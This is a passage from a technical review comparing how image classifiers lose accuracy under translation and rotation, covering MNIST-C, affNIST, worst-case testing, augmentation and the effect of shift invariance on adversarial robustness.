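Reflection fills the gap with a mirror image of the pixels just inside the edge. When a digit moves only a few pixels, these pixels are all blank. But if a digit with a four-pixel margin moves seven pixels, about three columns of mirrored ink appear at the edge it moved away from. Rotation can have a similar effect. The corner of a 28×28 image is about 19 pixels from the centre, so after a 45-degree rotation its value should come from a point five pixels beyond the edge. Reflection instead takes the value from five pixels inside the edge,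 where there may be ink.

Reflection is more natural for photographs, where black corners would stand out. When Engstrom and colleagues compared the two rules on CIFAR-10, a network did best when tested with the rule used in its training. The figures below are worst-case accuracies for three networks, all trained on randomly shifted and rotated images.

| Fill used in training | Tested with black fill | Tested with reflection |
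|---|---|---|
| Black | 59.87% | 40.55% |
| Reflection | 41.46% | 53.95% |
| Both, at random | 56.95% | 52.60% |

Changing only the fill rule lowered the accuracy of the network trained with black fill by 19 percentage points. A tester who did not know this might blame the drop on the translations and rotations.

Some test sets also include noise or clutter. *Learning from Few Samples* (2021) uses random noise to fill the areas that rotation leaves empty. It also adds noise to its translated digits, on a 64×64 canvas, so that an algorithm cannot simply find the centre of mass and recentre them. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* places digits at random on a 60×60 canvas and adds six small patches cut from other digits. These additions prevent easy solutions but can cause errors themselves, so separating their effect from that of translation requires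 a control set of centred digits with the same noise or clutter.

### How far the digits move

A test set labelled "10 pixels" can mean that every digit moves exactly 10 pixels, or that each digit's displacement is drawn at random up to a maximum of 10. The random version is milder. Suppose the horizontal and vertical movements are each a whole number from −10 to 10, all equally likely. There are 21 × 21 = 441 possible translations. Taking the larger of the two movements as the size of the translation, only 80 of the 441, or 18%, have the full size of 10. The average size is

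t − t(2t − 1) / (3(2t + 1)),

where t is the maximum. For t = 10, this gives 7.0 pixels.

| Maximum | Average size | Share at the maximum | Share of 4 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 13.7 | 10% | 5% |

Kozyra and Reinert label their test sets by magnitude (0, 2, 4 and so on) but describe drawing each translation uniformly from a square of that "radius". Taken literally, this means a test set labelled 10 would have an average displacement of about 7, making it milder than one in which every digit moved exactly 10 pixels. A network that was always right for translations of up to 9 pixels and always wrong at 10 would score 82% on the randomly shifted set and 0% on the fixed one.

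All the shifts in the Google Research code are even numbers of pixels. For a network with a total stride of 2, each shift is a multiple of the stride, so the test would not detect the aliasing that a one-pixel shift can cause.

Engstrom and colleagues shifted digits by −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 or 3 pixels along each axis. Of the 25 combinations, 16 include a 1.5-pixel shift along at least one axis. These shifts require interpolation, so the translation test also includes some blurring.

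### Random and worst-case transformations

A random test applies one random transformation to each image and reports the average accuracy. A worst-case test applies many transformations to each image and counts the image as correct only if the network classifies every version correctly. For MNIST, Engstrom and colleagues combined their 25 translations with 31 angles between −30 and 30 degrees, giving 775 versions of each digit. They also used an intermediate test that tries 10 random transformations per image.

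These tests can give very different results for the same network. For example, if a network failed on 8 of the 775 versions of every digit, its accuracy would be 99% in the random test, about 90% in the worst-of-10 test and 0% in the full worst-case test.

The usual way to find a damaging change to an image is to follow the gradient of the network's loss, but this worked poorly for translation and rotation. On MNIST, the loss has large flat regions where the gradient gives little indication of which way to go. Trying every combination on a grid of values is feasible because only the two displacements and the angle vary. Adding transformations to the grid can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so figures from studies with different grids are not directly comparable.

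The worst case is more relevant than the average if someone may be trying to fool the classifier. The definitions of benign and harmful shifts use the expected loss, which is an average, so testing for them requires transformations chosen at random.

### Blur, angles and labels

Most rotations also blur the digit slightly, and how much depends on the interpolation method. Bilinear interpolation, which Engstrom and colleagues used, averages the four nearest pixels. If a vertical line one pixel wide with a value of 255 falls halfway between two columns, it becomes two columns of about 128. The Google Research code uses spline interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the pixel values. This keeps edges sharper but can produce values slightly outside the original range.

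MNIST strokes are usually more than one pixel wide, so blur from interpolation probably explains little of the accuracy lost at large rotations. It could matter more at small angles. One way to check is to rotate each digit by some angle and then back. The digit is upright again but has been interpolated twice, so any loss of accuracy comes from the blur.

Testers also use very different ranges of angles. Kozyra and Reinert used ten angles from −90 to 72 degrees, in steps of 18. *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* drew angles uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees, so the average turn was 45 degrees. The Google Research code rotates digits by 15 to 180 degrees, in steps of 15. "Accuracy under rotation" can therefore refer to anything from a slight tilt to an upside-down digit.

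As the range of rotations widens, it becomes less certain that the original label is still right. A 1 turned by 90 degrees is a horizontal line, which people might not recognise as a digit unless they knew it had been rotated. *Learning from Few Samples* leaves out digits that rotation makes ambiguous, such as 6 and 9. Kozyra and Reinert limited the range to 90 degrees in either direction, which also avoids that confusion, although some digits at the ends of the range may still be hard to read.

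### The design of MNIST-C

Podkopaev and Ramdas took their transformed digits from MNIST-C, a public set of corrupted versions of the MNIST test images. Mu and Gilmer (2019) describe in *MNIST-C* how they chose its 15 corruptions from an initial list of 31. Four are geometric (shear, scale, rotate and translate), and the others include noise, blur, fog, brightness changes, and lines drawn across the digit.

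Mu and Gilmer had four requirements:

- Each corruption had to lower the accuracy of various models.
- A person had to see the same digit as before.
- The corruption had to be something a classifier could plausibly meet in use. They counted translation and rotation as changes in the position of the camera.
- The set as a whole had to be varied, without corruptions that looked alike or affected the models in much the same way.

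For each corruption, they adjusted the severity until it exposed weaknesses in convolutional networks without changing the digit's identity. They checked the labels by eye and found that a person could easily classify most of the images a simple network got wrong.

The MNIST-C paper describes its translate and rotate corruptions only as affine transformations, a family that also includes scaling and shearing. It does not give the distance in pixels or the angle in degrees, and refers readers to the released code for details. ImageNet-C, the benchmark of corrupted photographs that inspired MNIST-C, has five levels of severity for each corruption. MNIST-C has no such levels, according to the documentation of Torch-Uncertainty, a software library that includes the dataset, so testers cannot use it to plot accuracy against distance or angle.

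This limits what MNIST-C can show about translation and rotation. If a network does worse on translate than on rotate, smaller translations or larger rotations might have reversed the order. Because Mu and Gilmer chose severities that caused errors, the dataset is also a poor guide to how often translations of ordinary size would cause them. Podkopaev and Ramdas's finding that translation was the most harmful change applies to these images and to a network trained on clean, centred digits.

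*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021), which tests ways of adapting a trained network to new data, treats the translate corruption separately for another reason. It gives average results on MNIST-C both with and without translate because several of its methods keep the final classifier fixed, and their assumptions no longer hold when the digits move.

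### The larger canvas of affNIST

The University of Toronto's *affNIST*, last updated in 2013, adds 6 blank pixels to each side of the MNIST image, making a 40×40 canvas on which a typical digit can move about ten pixels in any direction. It rotates each digit by up to 20 degrees, shears it, stretches or shrinks it by up to 20% in each direction, and then moves it anywhere that keeps all its ink on the canvas. A digit enlarged to 24 pixels can therefore move only about eight pixels in any direction.

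The dataset contains 32 randomly transformed versions of each of the 70,000 original digits. Because every version combines several transformations, a tester cannot separate the effects of translation and rotation using a single accuracy figure. But the dataset records the exact transformation for each image, so the tester can group results by translation distance or rotation angle. It also includes centred, untransformed digits on the same 40×40 canvas, so the tester can train a network on padded images without showing it any translations.

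## How much accuracy falls under translation and under rotation

Published tests differ on whether translation or rotation does more damage to a convolutional network trained on ordinary MNIST. In one, rotation caused about three times as many errors as translation, but in another, translation caused about seven times as many as rotation. The tests used different networks, translation distances and rotation angles.

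### Shifts of 3 pixels and turns of 30 degrees

Engstrom and colleagues took a small network from a programming tutorial and replaced its fully connected layer with two more convolutional layers followed by global average pooling. They trained it on unmodified MNIST digits, then shifted the test digits by up to 3 pixels along each axis, about a tenth of the image width, and rotated them by up to 30 degrees in either direction. The network was 99.31% accurate on unmodified digits.

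| Transformation | Random | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 98.61% | 89.80% |
| Rotation | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| Both | 94.23% | 26.02% |

The worst-case figures come from the grid described in the previous section, using its 25 translations, its 31 rotations or all 775 combinations.

Random translation doubled the error rate, from 0.69% to 1.39%, and random rotation raised it to 4.32%. This is roughly what we would expect from a network with global pooling, which tolerates translation much better than rotation. But a fully translation-invariant network would have lost no accuracy under translation, and this one misclassified about a tenth of the digits under at least one shift of 3 pixels or less. Downsampling, border effects and the blur from 1.5-pixel shifts could all have contributed.

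Rotation also lowered accuracy more than translation did on photographs. Standard training on photographs includes random cropping, which shifts the objects, so the fairest comparison with MNIST uses networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained without it. Rotations were again limited to 30 degrees and translations to about a tenth of the image width, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet.

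| Dataset | Unmodified | Random translation | Random rotation | Worst-case translation | Worst-case rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.34% | 81.95% | 69.23% | 46.07% | 18.34% |
| ImageNet | 70.81% | 66.75% | 62.78% | 45.17% | 34.17% |

Random cropping during training raised worst-case accuracy under translation by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. It also raised worst-case accuracy under rotation by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet.

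Unlike the other networks, one MNIST network lost more accuracy under translation than under rotation. Engstrom and colleagues had trained it to resist small changes to individual pixel values, and its worst-case accuracy was 34.13% under translation and 72.03% under rotation.

### Why the combination is so much worse

The standard MNIST network's worst-case accuracy under combined translation and rotation is 26.02%, far lower than you would expect from the separate results. It failed on 10.20% of digits under some translation and on 29.02% under some rotation. Even if these were all different digits, they would make up only 39.22% of the total, but the network failed on 73.98% under the combinations. At least a third of all digits therefore caused an error only when they were both shifted and rotated.

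One likely reason is that each transformation reduces the network's margin, the gap between the score for the right digit and the highest score for a wrong one. Suppose the margin is 5, and the worst rotation and the worst translation each reduce it by 3. Neither changes the answer alone, but together they reduce the margin by 6, so the network picks a wrong digit.

The combined test also has many more chances to find an error, and the random results show that this matters. Random translation lowered accuracy by 0.70 percentage points, random rotation by 3.63, and the two together by 5.08, which is only slightly more than the sum of the separate drops, so combining a typical shift and turn is not especially harmful.

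The errors were also unevenly spread. About 10% of the digits that the network originally classified correctly failed under at least a fifth of the combinations. Most failed under only a few, which a random test would usually miss.

### Grid search and gradient search

Searching for the worst transformation with gradients gives a much higher worst-case accuracy than checking the full grid. Engstrom and colleagues started from a random shift and angle and took 200 small steps in the direction that increases the loss, which left the MNIST network with an accuracy of 79.84%. Picking the worst of ten random transformations left 73.32%, and the full grid left 26.02%.

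Gradient search usually works well for attacks that adjust every pixel separately. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives far too many combinations to try but also many directions in which the loss can rise. With only three values to adjust, the search can easily get stuck on a low peak or in one of the flat regions mentioned earlier. The angles at which a network fails also don't form one continuous range. It might misclassify a digit at 10 and 20 degrees but not at 15, so a search that moves gradually from one angle to the next can stop too early.

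### Checks for cropping and black corners

Engstrom and colleagues checked, only on photographs, whether the errors came from side effects of moving the image. The padded-canvas test from the previous section largely ruled out cropping as the cause. Rotation usually lowers accuracy more than translation does, but in this test an ImageNet network trained on padded images without random cropping had a worst-case accuracy of 8.87% under translation and 10.97% under rotation.

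The other check replaced the black areas left by each transformation with a reflection of the image. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this raised accuracy under random combinations from 60.76% to 66.42%, so the black areas probably explain some of the average loss. But worst-case accuracy fell from 8.08% to 5.37%, so most of the damage remained without the black areas. The paper's main results give 2.80% rather than 8.08% for what appears to be the same test with black fill, without explaining the difference.

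Cropping and black fill are unlikely to explain much of the accuracy loss on MNIST, because the background is already black and a 3-pixel shift usually fits within the margin around the digit.

### What augmentation changed

Training on randomly shifted and rotated digits, within the same limits as the test, raised worst-case accuracy on MNIST under combined translation and rotation from 26.02% to 95.79%. Worst-case accuracy was 98.66% under translation alone and 98.23% under rotation alone, so the difference between the two nearly disappeared.

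Engstrom and colleagues then tried ten random transformations of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. This raised worst-case accuracy under the combination to 97.32%, but took about six times as long as standard training.

Ordinary augmentation was less effective on photographs. On CIFAR-10 it raised worst-case accuracy under combined translation and rotation from 2.80% to 58.90%. On ImageNet it raised this accuracy only from 31.42% to 32.90%, and accuracy on unmodified images fell from 75.96% to 65.96%.

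### The opposite result on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer tested a plain convolutional network, trained only on clean MNIST, on the 15 corruptions in MNIST-C. Its error rate was 0.78% on clean digits, 6.27% on the rotate corruption and 43.67% on translate. Translate was the hardest corruption for this network, followed by one that reduces each digit to its outlines, at 32.83%.

The other five models in the study also did much worse on translate than on rotate. Three were convolutional networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. One was a capsule network, which represents the poses of an object's parts, and one classified digits by modelling how each class generates images. Across all six models, accuracy ranged from 50% to 64% on translate and from 91% to 94% on rotate.

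Mu and Gilmer offer no specific explanation for the failure on translate, beyond having set the severity of every corruption to expose weaknesses.

After training on translated digits, the same network classified 99.07% of the translate images correctly. The images must therefore still contain enough of each digit to identify it, which rules out cropping as the main cause of the earlier errors. The network's architecture was also capable of the task, but the network had not been trained on enough digits away from the centre.

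Training on 30 corruptions other than translation raised accuracy on translated digits from 56.33% to 87.39%. Some of those corruptions, such as shearing and scaling, also move parts of the digit, which may be why they helped.

The two MNIST studies report similar accuracies under rotation, with 95.68% for Engstrom and colleagues and 93.73% for MNIST-C. Their accuracies under translation differ widely, at 98.61% and 56.33% respectively. Engstrom and colleagues used short random shifts and a network with global pooling. The MNIST-C paper doesn't specify the distance of its shifts or the layers of its plain network. Longer shifts, flattening in place of global pooling, or both could explain the difference.

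### Photographs in every position on a larger canvas

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how accuracy falls as the shift grows. To measure this, Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, trained networks on 32×32 CIFAR-10 photographs centred in a 48×48 frame. A photograph can move up to 8 pixels in each direction within the frame, which gives 17×17 = 289 positions. Gunasekar measured accuracy on the whole test set at each position.

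No part of a photograph left the frame, and the border had the average colour of the training images. Training and test images had the same border, so only the position changed.

The first two rows of the table are for a ResNet-18 trained without augmentation.

| Network | Accuracy at the centre | Accuracy at the worst position |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalisation | 90.85% | 81.82% |
| ResNet-18, group normalisation | 91.48% | 87.97% |
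| ResNet-18, group normalisation, trained with random crops and mirror images | 95.96% | 95.63% |

Moving the photographs by two pixels in total, horizontal and vertical steps combined, could reduce the accuracy of the ordinary network with batch normalisation by more than 5%. Accuracy here is the average at one position, and the share of photographs classified correctly in all 289 positions would be lower.

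Batch normalisation rescales feature maps using averages collected during training. Gunasekar suggests that these averages no longer fit when the photographs are shifted. Group normalisation calculates the averages from the image being classified, which may explain why it loses less accuracy. The choice of normalisation is therefore another possible source of sensitivity to translation, besides downsampling and borders.

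All five architectures in the study lost accuracy when trained without augmentation. Adding Zhang's blur to the ResNet-18 made it more robust but did not remove the loss. The two non-convolutional networks, a vision transformer and a network built from fully connected layers, were 78% and 80% accurate at the centre. The worst drops for such networks were about 30 to 50%, compared with about 10% for the convolutional ones. Convolution thus gave substantial protection but did not make the network invariant.

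A little augmentation closed most of the gap for convolutional networks. The crops in the table moved the training images by at most 4 pixels, yet the network stayed accurate under shifts of 8. Even crops of 1 pixel made convolutional networks nearly as accurate at the edges of the frame as at the centre. Gunasekar did not test rotation.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent image models still tend to lose more accuracy under rotation than under translation, but many of the tests compare a large rotation with a small or wrap-around shift. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports one of the clearest contrasts. It tests how well DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, divides photographs into labelled regions. The score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, with 1 as a perfect match. DINOv2 scored 0.762 on unmodified photographs, 0.760 after a wrap-around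 shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the features that several image models, including DINOv2, compute before and after rotation. The features remained very similar up to about 30 degrees and then diverged, most steeply for DINOv2. Similar features do not guarantee the same answer, but a test limited to 20 degrees would probably find a much smaller drop in accuracy than one using quarter turns.

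In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They shifted each image sideways by up to 16 pixels, with wrap-around, and rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction. The first two columns of figures give the share of transformed images for which the answer changed. The last two give the share of original images with at least one transformed version that changed the answer.

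| Model | Answers changed by translation | Answers changed by rotation | Images affected by translation | Images affected by rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 14% | 24% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 7% | 11% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5% | 16% | 14% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5% | 12% | 14% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 8% | 17% | 16% |

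For every model except GPT-4o, a single rotation was more likely than a single shift to change the answer. For GPT-4o, the two were equally likely to do so. Translation still affected more images for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, probably because the test included eight shifts but only two rotations, so translation had more chances to change an answer.

Some of the changed answers may also have been correct, because rotating an image can change the right answer to questions such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. The type of image mattered too. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rotation changed 13% of answers about documents and translation changed 7%, but on a benchmark of more general images, rotation changed 7% and translation 8%. Newer models may behave differently.

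Translation can also reduce the accuracy of newer architectures. Michaeli and Soudry tested translation but not rotation. In the worst case, wrap-around shifts of up to 6 pixels reduced the ordinary XCiT-Small transformer's accuracy on ImageNet from 82.0% to 70.9%, and the smaller XCiT-Nano's from 70.4% to 50.9%.

*GC-LIF* reports that convolutional networks trained only on upright images lost between 19 and 59 percentage points of accuracy when the test images included quarter turns. The largest losses were on datasets of written characters. When the test images also included mirror images, accuracy on MNIST was 38.40%, compared with 93.56% for a network trained with augmentation.

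A network without convolution can be sensitive to translation as well as rotation. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained such a network on MNIST digits with a noisy background, using shifts of up to 4 pixels and rotations of up to 72 degrees. Its accuracy fell sharply for both shifts and rotations beyond these ranges. This fits the earlier explanation that convolutional networks tolerate translation because they share filters across positions.

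### Why pixels and degrees are hard to compare

Translation is measured in pixels and rotation in degrees, so claiming that rotation is worse than translation requires a common scale. There are several reasonable scales for comparing a shift of three pixels with a rotation of 30 degrees.

One is how far the ink moves. A translation moves all of it by the same distance. A rotation by an angle θ moves ink at a distance r from the centre by

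d = 2r sin(θ/2).

A 30-degree rotation moves ink 10 pixels from the centre by 5.2 pixels, and ink 2 pixels from the centre by 1.0. If the ink were spread evenly over a disc of radius 10 pixels, random rotations of up to 30 degrees would move it by 1.7 pixels on average, and random translations of up to 3 pixels along each axis would move it by 2.3. By this measure, Engstrom and colleagues' rotations were the smaller change, yet they caused three times as many errors, which supports the view that their network was more sensitive to rotation than to translation.

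A test can also base its ranges of translation and rotation on how much each varies in practice. A scanner might misplace a form by several pixels but tilt it by only a degree or two, while someone might hold a phone camera at almost any angle. The same network could then lose more accuracy under translation in the first case and under rotation in the second.

A third option is to match transformations by how hard the digit becomes for people to read. This would take into account digits that become ambiguous when rotated, but it would require tests with human readers, and the result might differ from digit to digit.

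A tester can avoid choosing a scale by measuring accuracy at many distances and angles and finding which ones cause the same loss. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026), the source of the VGG-16 comparison in the section on pooling, has enough data for a rough example. Translations of up to 50 pixels in each direction lowered the original VGG-16's accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points. Under rotation, its accuracy fell roughly in a straight line from about 73% and was still above 62% at 20 degrees, a loss of at most about 11 points.

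For that network, the average translation lowered accuracy about as much as a rotation of 16 to 20 degrees. In a test, translation would have lowered accuracy more than 10-degree rotations but probably less than 30-degree rotations.

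## Training on transformed images and the effect on adversarial robustness

When a network's architecture doesn't make it invariant to a transformation, training on transformed images can often teach it to tolerate that transformation. How far the tolerance extends depends on which training images are transformed and how. Some networks that tolerate translation or rotation are also easier to fool with tiny changes to individual pixels, so gaining this tolerance may reduce adversarial robustness.

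### Augmentation against architecture on MNIST

In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kauderer-Abrams (2018) compared the effects of augmentation and architecture using MNIST digits in a 40×40 frame, which leaves room for shifts of 10 pixels. One training set had 50,000 centred digits. The other had 12,500 of those digits, each in four random positions, which also made 50,000 images.

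Kauderer-Abrams measured sensitivity by shifting a test digit and dividing the distance the network's ten scores moved by the typical distance between the scores of different classes. A result of 0 means perfect invariance, and 1 means the shift moved the scores as far as the typical distance between classes.

Five networks with one or two convolutional layers and up to two max-pooling layers were each much less sensitive to translation after training on shifted digits than any of them was after training on centred ones. Even a network with a single convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was less sensitive than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits. Deeper networks were more invariant when trained on shifted digits, but extra layers made no consistent difference when the training digits were centred.

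Kauderer-Abrams concludes that architecture plays only a secondary role in translation invariance. However, all five networks flattened their feature maps and passed them to a fully connected layer. The experiment shows that adding layers to such a network does little for invariance, but it did not test global pooling, the architectural change that helped most in other studies.

### Invariance that carries over to new images

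Biscione and Bowers tested whether learned invariance extends to objects a network has seen in only one place. For example, a network trained on letters in many positions, and then on the digit 3 only at the left edge, might still recognise the 3 on the right.

The researchers resized each image to 50×50 pixels and placed it on a black 224×224 canvas. They made two versions of each dataset, one with every image at the middle of the left edge and one with the images scattered over the whole canvas. They trained a network first on the scattered version of one dataset, then on the one-location version of another. Finally, they tested it on the scattered version of the second dataset, reusing the training images so that any errors would come from the change of position and not from unfamiliar handwriting.

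VGG-16 was 96.8% accurate on MNIST digits across the canvas after training on handwritten letters in scattered positions and then on the digits at one location. Without the first stage, its accuracy was at chance. Training on ImageNet first also helped. With it, VGG-16 recognised 84% of letters across the canvas after seeing them in one place, compared with about 5% without ImageNet training. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this benefit came from random cropping of the ImageNet photographs.

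The tolerance usually carried over when the second dataset was simpler than the first, but often did not when the second was harder. For example, a network trained on MNIST digits at different positions did not show the same tolerance on pictures of clothing. Either the network had never learned a general tolerance, or it had lost it during the second stage of training.

One result supports the second explanation. A network learned to recognise at least 95% of scattered 3D objects and was then trained further on the same objects at one location. Its accuracy on the scattered objects fell to 79.56%.

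To check for invariance before any such loss, Biscione and Bowers compared the responses in the network's second-to-last layer. With T for the average similarity between an object and its shifted copy, and U for the average similarity between different objects, their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

The score equals 1 if shifting an object doesn't change the network's response, and 0 if shifting it changes the response as much as replacing it with another object would. Subtracting U matters because a network that responds almost identically to every image would have a high T without recognising anything.

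The measure was below 0.2 in almost all cases before training. After training on images at scattered locations, it averaged 0.83 on datasets the network had never seen, but it fell again after further training on images at one location. Networks can therefore learn to tolerate translation of new objects, but later training can weaken this tolerance. For MNIST tests, this means that adapting a pretrained network to ordinary centred digits may remove some of its original tolerance.

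### Where learned invariance stops

Covering the whole canvas during training is not enough to make a network translation invariant. Biscione and Bowers divided the canvas into nine areas and showed only two letters in each. The network recognised the letters only in their own areas and did not learn a tolerance to translation that carried over to digits. In another test, all the letters appeared across three-quarters of the canvas, and the network generalised only partly to the empty quarter. The network also did not become fully invariant to the position of letters confined to one quarter, even when other letters appeared everywhere.

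Learned invariance can also depend on how the experimenter makes the images. Azulay and Weiss found that augmentation on CIFAR-10 mainly helped with images made by the same procedure as the augmented training images. Gunasekar found that training with crops of up to 4 pixels protected networks against shifts of 8 pixels. The two findings are compatible because Gunasekar's test photographs differed from the training photographs only in position.

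On MNIST, training on one kind of shift can make a classifier less robust to another. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained one classifier on clean digits only and others on both clean digits and digits shifted either vertically or horizontally. Compared with training on clean digits only, adding vertical shifts improved accuracy on vertically shifted digits but reduced it on horizontally shifted ones. Adding horizontal shifts had the opposite effect.

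One possible reason is that vertical shifts make a stroke's vertical position a poor clue to the digit, so the network relies more on the stroke's horizontal position. A network with global pooling would be less able to do this. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the classifier was convolutional, so the result is better evidence about augmentation than about convolutional networks.

Zhang and colleagues' solution is a model that separately represents the digit's class, the writing style and the manipulation of the image. The model can use unlabelled test images to adjust the part that represents the manipulation, and it learned a vertical shift from 1% of the shifted test images. After training on shifts in one direction, it remained robust to shifts in the other.

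*Training or Architecture?* (2021) recommends changing the architecture to handle transformations with a simple mathematical structure, such as rotation, and changing the training to handle those that are hard to describe mathematically.

### Training on the worst transformation

Ordinary augmentation transforms each image at random, so a network may rarely see the particular shifts and angles at which it fails. Worst-case training searches for them. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, combined this search with a penalty for giving different outputs to two versions of an image. For a training image x with label y, the procedure is as follows:

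1. Draw several random combinations of shift and rotation, usually ten, and apply each to x.
2. Run the network on every version and calculate the loss.
3. Keep the version with the highest loss, x′.
4. Measure how much the network's outputs for x and x′ differ.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ h(f(x), f(x′)).

Here, ℓ is the ordinary loss, h is the difference between the outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 99% for the original image and 60% for the rotated one. Both answers are correct, but the penalty still pushes the outputs closer together. Some versions of the method choose the transformation with the largest penalty instead of the one with the highest loss.

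Yang and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The worst-case figures below use Engstrom and colleagues' grid of shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ.

| Training | SVHN, unmodified | SVHN, worst case | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, worst case |
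|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Random shifts and rotations | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Random, with penalty | 96.23% | 90.92% | 89.47% | 73.22% |
| Worst of ten | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.13% | 92.71% | 90.41% | 77.47% |
| Group-convolutional network, random shifts and rotations | 95.05% | 84.9% | 93.08% | 71.64% |

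Adding the penalty to training on the worst of ten transformations of each image removed between a fifth and a quarter of the remaining worst-case errors. Training with the penalty on a single random transformation per image worked slightly better than training on the worst of ten without it, and took much less computing time. Using 20 transformations instead of ten helped little and roughly tripled the training time.

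Gradient search was useful in training, although it is poor at finding a network's worst errors in a test. A network trained with five gradient steps per image reached a worst-case accuracy of 78.93% on CIFAR-10.

The networks trained with the penalty also had higher worst-case accuracy than the group-convolutional network. But the group-convolutional network has built-in equivariance to quarter turns and reflections, and the test used rotations of at most 30 degrees, so the comparison does not show that training beats an architecture designed for the rotations in the test.

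Training can also encourage equivariance with a loss term that penalizes departures from it. *Implicit Equivariance in Convolutional Networks* (2021) adds such a term when training an ordinary convolutional network. On rotated MNIST, this network was about as accurate as a steerable one.

### When robustness need not reduce accuracy

On SVHN, worst-case training also improved accuracy on unmodified images. Yang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, robustness to transformations need not reduce this accuracy if all versions of an image have the same label probabilities. In that case, the position or angle of a digit carries no information about its class, so ignoring it does not make a classifier less accurate. The condition fails if the range of rotations is wide enough to turn a 6 into a 9.

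If, in addition, the ordinary data contain all the transformed versions, the theorem shows that every classifier with the lowest possible loss must be invariant. House numbers in photographs naturally appear at various angles, which may be why training for robustness helped on SVHN. MNIST digits are centred, so a classifier can reach the lowest possible loss on MNIST and still fail on shifted digits.

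### Worst-case training on MNIST

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) applied worst-case training to MNIST with the same limits of 3 pixels and 30 degrees. It also tried an evolution strategy, which stores the most damaging transformation found so far for each training image. The strategy randomly changes that transformation and keeps the new one if it is more damaging. It widens the search after a success and narrows it after a failure.

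| Training | Unmodified | Worst of ten | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.05% | 27.19% | 0.00% |
| Worst of ten | 98.91% | 96.81% | 87.16% |
| Evolution strategy, 10 tries | 98.88% | 95.97% | 86.24% |
| Evolution strategy, 50 tries | 98.92% | 96.76% | 90.08% |

Worst-case training barely reduced accuracy on unmodified digits. With ten tries per image, the evolution strategy did slightly worse than random search. It did better with 50 tries, but training took about five times as long. Barbany Mayor did not test random search with 50 tries, so the gain may come from the extra tries rather than the evolution strategy.

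The project reports that augmentation made the network less robust than standard training did, but the augmentation used only mirror images, with no shifts or rotations. This result is therefore little evidence of how augmentation with the transformations used in the test would affect robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues' MNIST network was more accurate on the full grid than Barbany Mayor's, both before worst-of-ten training (26.02%) and after it (97.32%). Engstrom and colleagues' network used global average pooling, whereas Barbany Mayor's ended in fully connected layers. The studies also differed in other ways, but the results fit the view that architecture still matters when training includes transformed images.

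Finding the worst transformation becomes harder as more kinds of transformation are allowed. When Barbany Mayor added shearing and scaling, the network trained on the worst of ten transformations was 75.91% accurate against the worst of ten and 39.58% accurate against the worst of 100.

### How shift invariance can shrink the margin

The worst case so far has been the worst shift or rotation, but adversarial robustness more often means resistance to small changes in pixel values that an attacker chooses to cause an error. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that invariance to translation can weaken this resistance.

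Their example has two classes with one image each. Both images are grey, with a value of 0 at every pixel except for one dot, which is 1 in the first class and −1 in the second. A linear classifier multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight and adds the results. The squares of the weights must sum to 1 so that classifiers are comparable. The margin here is the difference between the two classes' scores, which for such a classifier is also the width of the gap between the classes in pixel space.

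If the dot never moves, the best classifier puts a weight of 1 on its pixel and 0 everywhere else. The two images score 1 and −1, so the margin is 2.

Now suppose the classifier must give the right answer wherever the dot is. A light dot at pixel i scores w_i, and a dark dot at pixel j scores −w_j. The lowest score in the light class is the smallest weight, and the highest score in the dark class is minus the smallest weight, so

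margin = 2 × (smallest weight).

Since the squares of the weights sum to 1, the smallest weight can be at most 1/√d, which happens when all the weights are equal. The margin is then 2/√d. For a 28×28 image, d is 784 and √d is 28, so the margin falls from 2 to about 0.07. On a 64×64 canvas it would be about 0.03.

With equal weights, the classifier measures only the total brightness of the image. An attacker can darken every pixel by 1/784, or about 0.0013, which lowers the total for the light dot from 1 to 0. Any further darkening changes the answer, although the image looks the same. To fool the classifier that uses only the dot's pixel, the attacker has to remove the dot.

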